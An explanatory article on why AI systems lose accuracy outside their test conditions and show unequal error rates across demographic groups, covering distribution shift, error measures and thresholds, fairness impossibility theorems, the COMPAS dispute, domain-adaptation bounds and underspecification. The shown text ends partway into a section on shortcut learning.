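# AI systems outside their test conditions and unequal error rates across demographic groups

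## Testing, use and the ways errors are counted

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) system on records of some people, pictures or events, test it on more records of the same kind, and then release it for use in hospitals, police forces and benefit offices, or on phones. The people there may be older than those in the records, speak with another accent, or attend a clinic with a different make of scanner. Researchers call people and conditions out-of-distribution when they differ statistically from the training and test data, and a system is often less accurate for them. Systems also often have higher error rates for some demographic groups, such as women, older people or people with darker skin. The two problems overlap, because a group missing from the data is out-of-distribution when its members use the system. To study either problem, researchers have to specify what a test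 measures and which errors they are counting.

### What a test score measures

Most of these systems contain a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an output, such as the probability of pneumonia. To train it, developers run it on many examples whose right answers they already have, measure how far the outputs are from those answers, and adjust the numbers to reduce the average error. They want a small average error over everyone the model will ever serve, but they cannot collect data on everyone. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that they instead reduce the average error on a sample and hope that the average for the whole population will be close to it.

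A flexible model can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on others, so developers keep some examples back and score the finished model on those. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what such a score can support. Write f(x) for the model's output on input x, y for the right answer, and ℓ for a rule that scores the size of a miss. The test error is an average over n held-back examples:

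(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A model's average error on a test set estimates its average error over the population from which the test examples came. This estimate is justified if the examples played no part in building the model, were drawn independently from one fixed population, and are numerous enough.

Tests measure accuracy less precisely for small groups. If a model is right 90% of the time, a test on 1,000 people will usually give a result within about two percentage points of that figure. For a group with only 50 members in the test, the margin is about eight points, so the test can miss a large difference between groups.

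The condition about a fixed population matters more here, because adding examples does not satisfy it. Current methods correctly read about 99.87% of the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten numerals. That figure applies to numerals like the ones in the collection. It doesn't show how well the methods would read a child's homework photographed under a kitchen lamp, and a million more MNIST digits would not change this. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that anyone who draws a wider conclusion from a score is adding assumptions, and should state them and give some evidence for them.

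The textbook describes a startup its writers once worked with, which wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption as well as in disease. Testing the model on held-back samples from the same two sources would have confirmed this result, but in real use the test would not have been given to that mixture of patients and students. The company lost a lot of money.

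### How the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. Researchers in medicine, statistics and computer science also call it dataset shift or domain shift, among other names. Kinds of shift are usually classified by factoring p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with answer y. This probability equals p(x) × p(y | x), which is how common each input is times how likely each answer is given that input. It also equals p(y) × p(x | y), which is how common each answer is times how likely each input is given that answer. Each kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other factor unchanged.

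Suppose developers train a model on photographs of cats and dogs, and users then give it cartoons. The inputs have changed, but the relation between input and correct answer is the same, since a drawn cat is still a cat. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It causes errors because training did not constrain the model's outputs for cartoons.

Label shift is a change in the base rate, the share of a group that has a condition, when the condition itself looks much the same. Flu, for example, causes much the same fever and cough in January as in July, but far more of the people with those symptoms have flu in January. A model fitted to winter patients will therefore overstate the risk of flu in summer.

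In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. For example, people in different parts of the United States use different names for the same soft drink. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give a more serious example in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. The official definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, so a patient with the same readings could count as a case under one definition but not the other.

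The last kind, subpopulation shift, is the simplest to work out by hand. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data as a mixture of groups, each with its own distribution and share of the total. In use, the shares change but the groups stay the same. For example, a dictation program might get 95% of words right for adults and 70% for children. In an office where adults do 90% of the talking, it would score 92.5% overall. In a school where children do 80% of the talking, it would score 75%, even though its accuracy for each group is unchanged. Someone could predict the school result from the two group figures, but not from the 92.5% alone. For this reason researchers often report worst-group accuracy, here 70%, beside the average.

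Butler and colleagues write that most shifts in health care combine more than one kind. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm made by the software company Epic Systems, because the Covid-19 pandemic had caused spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that both the mix of patients and the link between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed.

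The right remedy for a shift also depends on its cause, which the statistics alone may not reveal. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators first try reweighting, which gives more influence to training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the second hospital's monitors produce different readings for the same patient. Calibrating the equipment fixes the problem. Some shifts can't be detected from the inputs at all. If people began to call every cat a "dog" and every dog a "cat", the pictures would look the same, but all of a classifier's previously correct labels would be wrong.

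### Counting errors

Take a clinic that screens 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. The numbers are invented.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Four measures come straight from the table:

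- The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the system wrongly flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the disease whom it misses: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the disease: 80 of 170, or about 47%.
- Accuracy is the share of all people whom it classifies correctly: 890 of 1,000, or 89%.

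Much confusion about these measures comes from their denominators. The system's false positive rate of 10% is the share of healthy people it flags, which is easily mistaken for the share of flags that are wrong. More than half of its flags are wrong, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. A patient who has just had a positive result needs the positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate and so can change from one clinic to the next even where the false positive and false negative rates stay the same. Accuracy can also mislead. A system that flagged nobody would miss every case of the disease but still be right about all 900 healthy people and score 90%, one point better than the system in the table.

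Suppose the 100 sick people fall into two groups, one of 60 and one of 40, and the system misses 6 people in the first and 14 in the second. The false negative rates are 10% and 35%. The difference of 25 percentage points is an error gap, which the overall rate of 20% does not show. The same system might wrongly flag 10% of the healthy people in each group and so have no gap in false positives. A claim that the system makes more errors on one group is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which errors.

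### Scores and thresholds

Most models produce a score, often a probability, rather than a yes or no. Someone then picks a decision threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a positive finding. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the ADNEX model as a case study. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. This was an external validation, a test of a finished model on data from a place or population not used to build it. At a threshold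 of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and missed 20, and it also flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its false negative rate was therefore about 5% and its false positive rate about 36%.

These lopsided rates are deliberate. A threshold of 10% amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, on the view that leaving a cancer under-treated is nine times as bad as operating unnecessarily. Clinicians in different countries proposed thresholds from 5%, which accepts up to nineteen unnecessary operations per necessary one, to 40%, which accepts up to three for every two. No calculation on the data can determine which threshold is right, and Van Calster and colleagues insist that the choice should rest on medical arguments rather than statistical ones.

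Calibration and ranking are two further properties of the scores themselves. Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. In a well-calibrated system, about 30% of people scored at 30% have the condition. ADNEX was less well calibrated in the later study, which found 23% more malignant tumours than the scores implied. Ranking is measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91.

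A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. If every ADNEX score were divided by 100, the order of the women would stay the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.91. But no score would exceed 1%, and at a threshold of 10% the model would flag nobody. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) point out in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* that the ROC curve depends only on rank and so carries no information about calibration. A hospital that receives a model with an excellent AUROC therefore still has to check its calibration on the hospital's own patients.

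### Bias in computer systems

In 1996 Batya Friedman, a computer scientist, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, published an account of how error rates relate to "bias", a word usually used as an accusation. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a workshop report from the same year (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), gives a short version, in which a technology is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. A regular error that leads to no unfair outcome does not count, and neither does a one-off injustice. On this definition an error gap is evidence of bias, but someone still has to argue that the gap is unfair.

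Friedman and Nissenbaum classified bias by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, customs and attitudes that predate the technology, and designers may pass it on unintentionally. For example, one workshop participant bought an adventure game for a daughter and found that the player could be a male thief, a male magician or a male warrior.

Technical bias comes from how designers resolve technical problems, including hardware limits and the effort to turn human matters into something a computer can handle. The report's example is a computerised punch-card voting system whose interface needed long written instructions. Less educated voters were more likely to spoil their ballots.

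Emergent bias appears only once real people use a system, typically some time after its designers have finished it, when the users, the state of knowledge or cultural values have changed. American educational programs of the period were often games that rewarded competitive, individual play. They could put pupils from cultures that favour cooperation at a disadvantage, even though the software had not changed.

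Emergent bias is an early statement of the problem that machine-learning researchers now call distribution shift. Friedman and colleagues traced it to populations "not originally targeted by the design". Emergent bias requires unfairness, whereas a distribution shift may harm everyone equally or no one. But it also covers interfaces and teaching games that have no test score that could fall. The workshop advised designers to write down which users and settings they had in mind, so that people outside that description could at least be warned.

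### Three claims

An AI system's test results may not carry over to actual use. In an analysis of a 2019 skin-lesion classification contest run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, the best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on images like those in the familiar benchmark. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate over the diagnoses, so that common ones do not dominate. On images chosen to better reflect clinical variety, the figure was 58.8%, according to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially hard to classify.

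A separate claim is that error rates differ across groups. The same review describes work by Daneshjou and colleagues, who tested dermatology systems on a diverse set of clinical images and found that they performed worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training on targeted examples narrowed the gap. Neither claim implies the other. A system can lose accuracy equally for all groups outside its test conditions, and one that performs in use exactly as it did in the test can still have an error gap between groups that nobody had measured.

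Vendors and officials sometimes call a system neutral because it applies one rule to everybody. The ADNEX threshold also applies to everybody, but its mistakes harm different women at 5% than at 40%. Somebody chose that threshold, along with the training data, the answer to predict and the error rate to report. Whether any system could be neutral is a separate dispute, but calling one neutral can hide those choices and the interests behind them.

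## What mathematics proves about errors in new populations

If group proportions or base rates differ between the test and actual use, anyone with the right figures can use arithmetic to calculate how certain error rates will change, without running the system again. The same kind of arithmetic shows that a system usually can't meet several popular definitions of fairness at once, which is why both sides in a dispute over American risk scores could be right about the numbers.

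### Group shares and the average

A system's overall error rate is the average of its error rates for each group, weighted by the group's share of the population. For two groups with shares w₁ and w₂ and error rates e₁ and e₂:

overall error = w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂

Suppose a system's error rate is 2% for one group and 20% for another. If the first group makes up 95% of the test set and the second makes up 5%, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. In a town where the two groups are the same size, the overall error rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20%, or 11%.

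The average would also be 2.9% if the error rate were 2.9% for everyone, or if it were zero for the large group and 58% for the small one. In the evenly divided town, the overall error rate would be 2.9% in the first case and 29% in the second.

The groups' weights also matter in training, because training usually reduces the average error. With a 95/5 split, cutting the large group's error by one percentage point lowers the average as much as cutting the small group's by 19 points. The training mix can therefore change the groups' error rates, which the formula takes as given. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated this with TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. When two large groups supplied 90% of the training examples and two small groups the rest, accuracy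 on a test with four equal groups averaged about 66%, but was about 31% for the worst group. The data were artificial, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about any real system.

### Base rates and positive results

The screening system in the clinic example flagged 80% of sick people, a figure known as its sensitivity, and 10% of healthy ones. With a base rate of 10%, about 47% of its flags were right. For any base rate p, the positive predictive value (PPV) is:

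PPV = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Suppose a specialist hospital uses the system and 20% of its patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are sick and the system flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 healthy patients, so 160 of 240 flags are correct, or 67%. A public health agency uses the same system to screen the general population, where 2% of people have the disease. Of 1,000 people, 20 are sick and the system flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy people, so only 16 of 114 flags are correct, or 14%.

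The same thing happens within one town if a disease is ten times as common in one group as in another. A doctor who treats a flag as equally strong evidence for both groups will be wrong about at least one of them. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same. They may differ, for instance, if the cases in the general population are milder and harder to detect.

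### One threshold for two groups

A model can rank people equally well in two groups and still have different error rates in each. Suppose the scores of people with and without a condition each follow a bell-shaped normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, the average score is 0 for people without the condition and 2 for people with it. In group B, every score is 0.5 higher, perhaps because its clinic uses a different scanner. Both clinics flag anyone who scores 1.5 or more.

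| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the condition | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score with the condition | 2 | 2.5 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| False negative rate | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The false positive rate is the share of healthy people who score above the threshold. In group A, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the healthy average, which gives a rate of 6.7% on a normal curve. In group B, it is only 1 standard deviation above, and the rate is 15.9%. The shift also lifts more of group B's sick people over the threshold, so the system misses fewer of them.

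Adding 0.5 to every score in a group doesn't change the AUROC, because the AUROC depends only on the difference between a sick person's score and a healthy person's score within that group. Equal AUROCs for two groups therefore don't rule out a large gap in their error rates. Similar threshold effects also occur in models that read X-rays and in police face searches.

In this example, a threshold of 2 for group B would remove both gaps. Whether it would also be fairer depends on the base rates, which are not in the table.

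### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that three requirements that seem fair conflict when base rates differ between groups: equal PPV, so that a flag means the same thing whoever receives it; an equal risk of a false alarm for people without the condition; and an equal risk of a miss for people with it.

The argument takes a few lines. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Among N people, pN have the condition, and the system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the condition gives the false positive rate:

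FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A group's false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the group's base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate. Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups, so the last two factors multiply to 0.433. In a group with a base rate of 50%, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is about 43%. In a group with a base rate of 30%, p/(1 − p) is 0.43 and the false positive rate is about 19%. The formula holds however the system works, so more data or better engineering cannot change these rates while the PPV and FNR stay the same. Apart from trivial cases, all three measures can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or the system produces no false positives.

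Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores rather than yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People without the condition have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the condition have the same average score in both groups.

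A system can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates: calibration in each group, the same average score across groups for people with the condition, and the same average score across groups for people without it. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the condition, and y the average score of its members with it. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0. Everyone with the condition then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

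If groups have equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but that score can't tell people apart. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including judgments by a panel of human experts.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces these conflicts to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed rival definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and found that the definitions could not all hold together. The paper also proves a more general result about the many criteria that compare one average across two groups, such as the share of people selected. If the groups' data differ in any way, then however many of these criteria a system satisfies, it always violates another, even when base rates are equal. Matsui Smola and Smola treat every such violation as unfairness. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's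 definition of bias, someone would still have to argue that the particular difference was unfair, so the result is better read as a warning against certifying a system by checklist.

Some researchers think the theorems exaggerate the practical problem because exact equality is a strict demand. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed a small gap on each measure. They found many models that approximately satisfied criteria that are incompatible in theory. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must come close to one of the two exceptions, but this leaves some room to satisfy the criteria approximately on other data when gaps of a few points are tolerable.

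Error rates and predictive values can also both match across groups if the base rates change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who adjust their behavior to the rule used to judge them, and constructs rules that produce this match. Chouldechova's equation still applies because it is arithmetic, so a single yes-or-no rule can do this only by making the groups' base rates equal. That may be possible for loan repayment, where incentives affect what people do, but hardly for the risk of an inherited disease.

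### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica journalists tested it on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and counted new arrests over two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as high.

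Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had high COMPAS scores. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low scores. Both gaps favoured white defendants, and the journalists concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that these were the wrong measures. It argued that a high score should mean the same thing for both races, and that COMPAS's high scores did. In ProPublica's tables, 63% of black defendants with high scores and 59% of white defendants with high scores were arrested again. The scores also ranked people about equally well within each race, putting a random pair in the right order a little over 62% of the time.

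Chouldechova showed how both sides could be right about the figures. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again within two years. With base rates that far apart and a similar PPV, the error rates had to differ. Moving the threshold would not have helped, since large gaps remained when only scores above 7 counted as high.

Any repair would have had a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the black false positive rate to the white level, while keeping the positive predictive value (PPV) equal, would have meant failing to flag about 70% of black defendants who were later arrested again. The alternative is to equalise both error rates and accept unequal PPVs. If both races had COMPAS's overall error rates, about 32% for false positives and 37% for false negatives, the equation gives a PPV of 67% for black defendants and 56% for white defendants.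 A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

The error gap would also lead to unequal penalties if courts based them on the scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives low scorers the minimum penalty and high scorers the maximum. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If a high score added a year in jail, black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of about two and a half months longer in jail than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

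In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment and found that everyone in the two-year file assessed after 1 April 2014 had been rearrested. The journalists had correctly dropped people they could not follow for two years, but had mistakenly kept those with a new arrest. This added 998 reoffenders and raised the rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Northpointe used the same data in its reply without noticing the problem, as did researchers in a growing number of papers.

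| | Black defendants, original | White defendants, original | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% |

The correction happens to show how PPV depends on the base rate. Removing reoffenders lowered the PPV for both races. It could not change the false positive rates, which count only people with no new arrest. It barely changed the false negative rates, because the removed reoffenders had much the same scores as those who remained. The journalists' main finding therefore still holds, but Northpointe's is slightly weaker because the gap in PPV grew from about four percentage points to about six.

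### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates are a poor measure of fairness. In their view, the impossibility theorems mainly show that several flawed criteria are incompatible, which is less troubling than a conflict between good criteria.

Suppose groups A and B keep their normal curves and 30% of each group has the condition. Someone in group A with a score of 1.5, right at the threshold, then has a 54% chance of having it, while someone in group B with the same score has a 30% chance. The system flags people in group B at a lower risk than people in group A, which looks like discrimination. Now suppose instead that the base rate is 30% in group A and 54% in group B. Every score then corresponds to the same risk in both groups, including 54% at the threshold. The system now flags everyone at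 the same level of risk, but its false positive and false negative rates in each group haven't changed, so nobody could distinguish the two situations from those rates alone.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to every group depends on how they treat people at the margin, close to the threshold, but an error rate averages over everyone on one side of it. The problem was already known from tests of human decisions. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates across races could give misleading results in practice as well as in theory.

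Corbett-Davies and Goel propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone, chosen by weighing the harm of detaining someone against the benefit of preventing a crime. They built such a model for violent crime from the Broward County data. It ranked black and white defendants about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violence, so a single threshold produced unequal false positive rates. With a threshold of 25%, which amounts to detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, the least harmful way to equalise those rates would be to use thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, but its explanation makes the direction clear.) Courts would then detain some white defendants while releasing black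 defendants who posed a higher risk, and if most violence happens within communities, black neighbourhoods would suffer the harm from those releases.

They also show that a false positive rate can fall for bad reasons. Blurring the scores of black defendants, by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score, equalised the false positive rates only when the AUROC for black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. The false positive rate for black defendants would also fall if police began arresting many black people for minor drug offences and courts released them because they posed little risk of violence. The group would then contain more people whom the system correctly left unflagged.

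This argument does not show that Northpointe's preferred measures are sound. A bank could score loan applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores would be calibrated by race, but the bank could still refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that less than half of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with over 60% of men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

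The strongest objection to the single threshold is that the base rates in the dispute measured arrests rather than actual reoffending. Chouldechova cites national figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as law-abiding may have committed offences. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the recorded base rates will differ even if both groups offend at the same rate.

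Suppose half the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police arrest 80% of the offenders in one and 50% in the other. Arrest records will show base rates of 40% and 25%. A model trained on them will give higher risk scores to people in the more heavily policed neighbourhood, and a calibration check won't detect the error because it uses the same arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem, which they call label bias. They recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, where researchers think the distortion is smaller, but concede there is no easy solution.

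Adjusting the data afterwards doesn't recover the missing information. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. Traditional measures then showed parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from an audit study, which tests employers directly instead of relying on their past decisions.

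Researchers have since re-analysed COMPAS to try to isolate the effect of race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates that black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher than other people's after controlling for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, and that Hispanic defendants' scores were 5% to 9% higher. Such estimates depend on which factors are controlled for. The COMPAS questionnaire has over 130 questions, and answers missing from the public data could account for some of the difference. Criminal history also reflects past policing, so controlling for it may hide part of the bias the study is meant to measure.

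*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tests whether black and white defendants with the same scores are rearrested at different speeds. A lasting difference would point to influences outside the algorithm, such as policing or real differences in behaviour, but would not show which were responsible.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument against equal error rates is convincing for outcomes like biopsy results, which don't depend on how closely the patient was watched. It is much weaker for arrests, because applying one threshold to recorded risk holds both groups to the same standard only if their records are equally complete. The Broward County data cannot show whether they are.

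### A bound on error in a new domain

All these calculations need figures for the new population, such as its base rate or the error rate for each group. A developer about to release a system often has only unlabelled examples from the new setting, meaning inputs without right answers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how large the error can be in that situation. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on email from existing users, the source domain S, and then given to a new user, the target domain T. Their bound is:

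ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the filter, ε_S(h) is its error rate on the existing users' email, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the new user's email. The error in the new domain is at most the sum of the error in the old domain, a measure of how much the inputs differ, and the combined error of the best single model for both domains.

The middle term, ½ d(S, T), depends on the kind of model. Any two filters that the developers could have chosen will disagree about some fraction of the existing users' email and some fraction of the new user's. The term is the largest difference between those two fractions over all possible pairs of filters, so differences in the email that no available filter could pick up don't affect it. Developers can estimate the term without labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell the two sets of email apart and measuring its accuracy.

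The term λ is the smallest possible sum of a filter's error rates in the two domains, and h* is the filter that achieves it. The proof compares h with h*. On the new user's email, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two filters disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than on the existing users' email, where it is at most the sum of the two filters' error rates. Combining these limits gives the bound.

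If the filter has an error rate of 3% on existing users, ½ d(S, T) is 10% and λ is 4%, its error rate for the new user is at most 17% and could be far lower.

Nobody can calculate λ without correct labels from the new domain. If people swapped the words "cat" and "dog", the pictures would not change, so d(S, T) would be zero, but a perfect classifier's error rate would go from zero to 100%. The bound still holds because any model that is right in one domain is wrong in the other, which makes λ 1, but nobody could work that out from unlabelled pictures. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some model does well in both domains, and say that when none does, training on the source alone can't be expected to work.

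That assumption may be reasonable for spam, if users mostly agree about what spam is. It is riskier for a sepsis model when the official definition of sepsis has changed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also warns that making the two sets of inputs more alike may not be enough when no single model has a low error on both. A developer with enough labelled cases to estimate λ could use them to measure the system's error in the new domain directly, and would not need the bound.

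Even the measurable part can be too loose to use. When developers estimate d(S, T) from samples, they have to add a margin that grows with the VC dimension, a measure of the models' flexibility. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled examples from each domain, the published formula gives a margin of about 68 percentage points. The resulting guarantee, that the error rate is below roughly 80%, would be of little use to a hospital.

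However, even a few labelled examples from the new domain are useful. Ben-David and colleagues also studied training that minimises a weighted combination of the errors on old and new data. The best weight depends on how different the domains are and how many examples each provides. In experiments on classifying text by sentiment, well-chosen weights gave better results than using only the old data, only the new data, or counting every example equally.

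## Training experiments on why accuracy fails to carry over

Ben-David and colleagues' bound gives an upper limit on how much accuracy a model can lose in a new setting, but it doesn't identify the cause. To find causes, researchers train a model many times, changing one thing each time, such as the share of training images that show women, and compare the results. If they repeat each run often enough to rule out chance, any difference must come from that change. These experiments are much weaker evidence about the size of error gaps in hospitals or police forces, because researchers often choose or build datasets in which the problem is severe.

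### Models that differ only by chance

Developers usually set some of a model's starting values at random and train it on examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so training on the same data with a new seed produces a different model. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable because their test scores are nearly the same.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether models that score alike on ordinary test data also behave alike under new conditions. One experiment used a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. The researchers trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning, the stage that adapts a general image model to a particular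 task. The ten versions had similar AUROCs on ordinary held-back photographs. Their AUROCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training, and the smaller number of these photographs (287 against 3,712) could not easily explain the difference. Two of the versions had almost identical calibration for the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration for the new one. Two clinics with the new camera could therefore have received versions that behaved quite differently, and the ordinary test would not have shown this.

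The researchers did the same with ten versions of a system that classifies skin conditions, and measured accuracy separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). For some skin types, accuracy varied more between versions than it did overall, so some versions would have looked fairer than others. Small groups give noisy results, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance would produce. Chance could explain the variation for types II, III and V. For type IV, with 798 cases, variation that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Because several skin types were tested, one such result is only suggestive, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

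They call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favours 3 and 7 over 5 and 5. Similarly, many rules for recognising disease can fit photographs from four types of camera, and those rules may give different answers for a fifth type. One of them may work well on every camera, but nothing in training favours it over the others.

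Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. The versions' word error rates (roughly, the share of words the system gets wrong) differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on audiobooks held back from training. They differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, where the version that did best on audiobooks did worst. In a comparison of three seeds at three levels of audio compression, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8%. Compression mattered far more than the seed for the gaps by age and gender. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

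Studies of speech recognition usually report the error gap from a single training run, so a difference between two systems' gaps may be partly due to chance. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar point about medical imaging, where variation between random seeds means that more evidence is needed to show that one model is better than another.

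### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study shortcuts. They placed photographed birds on new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. The model had to tell the two kinds apart. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

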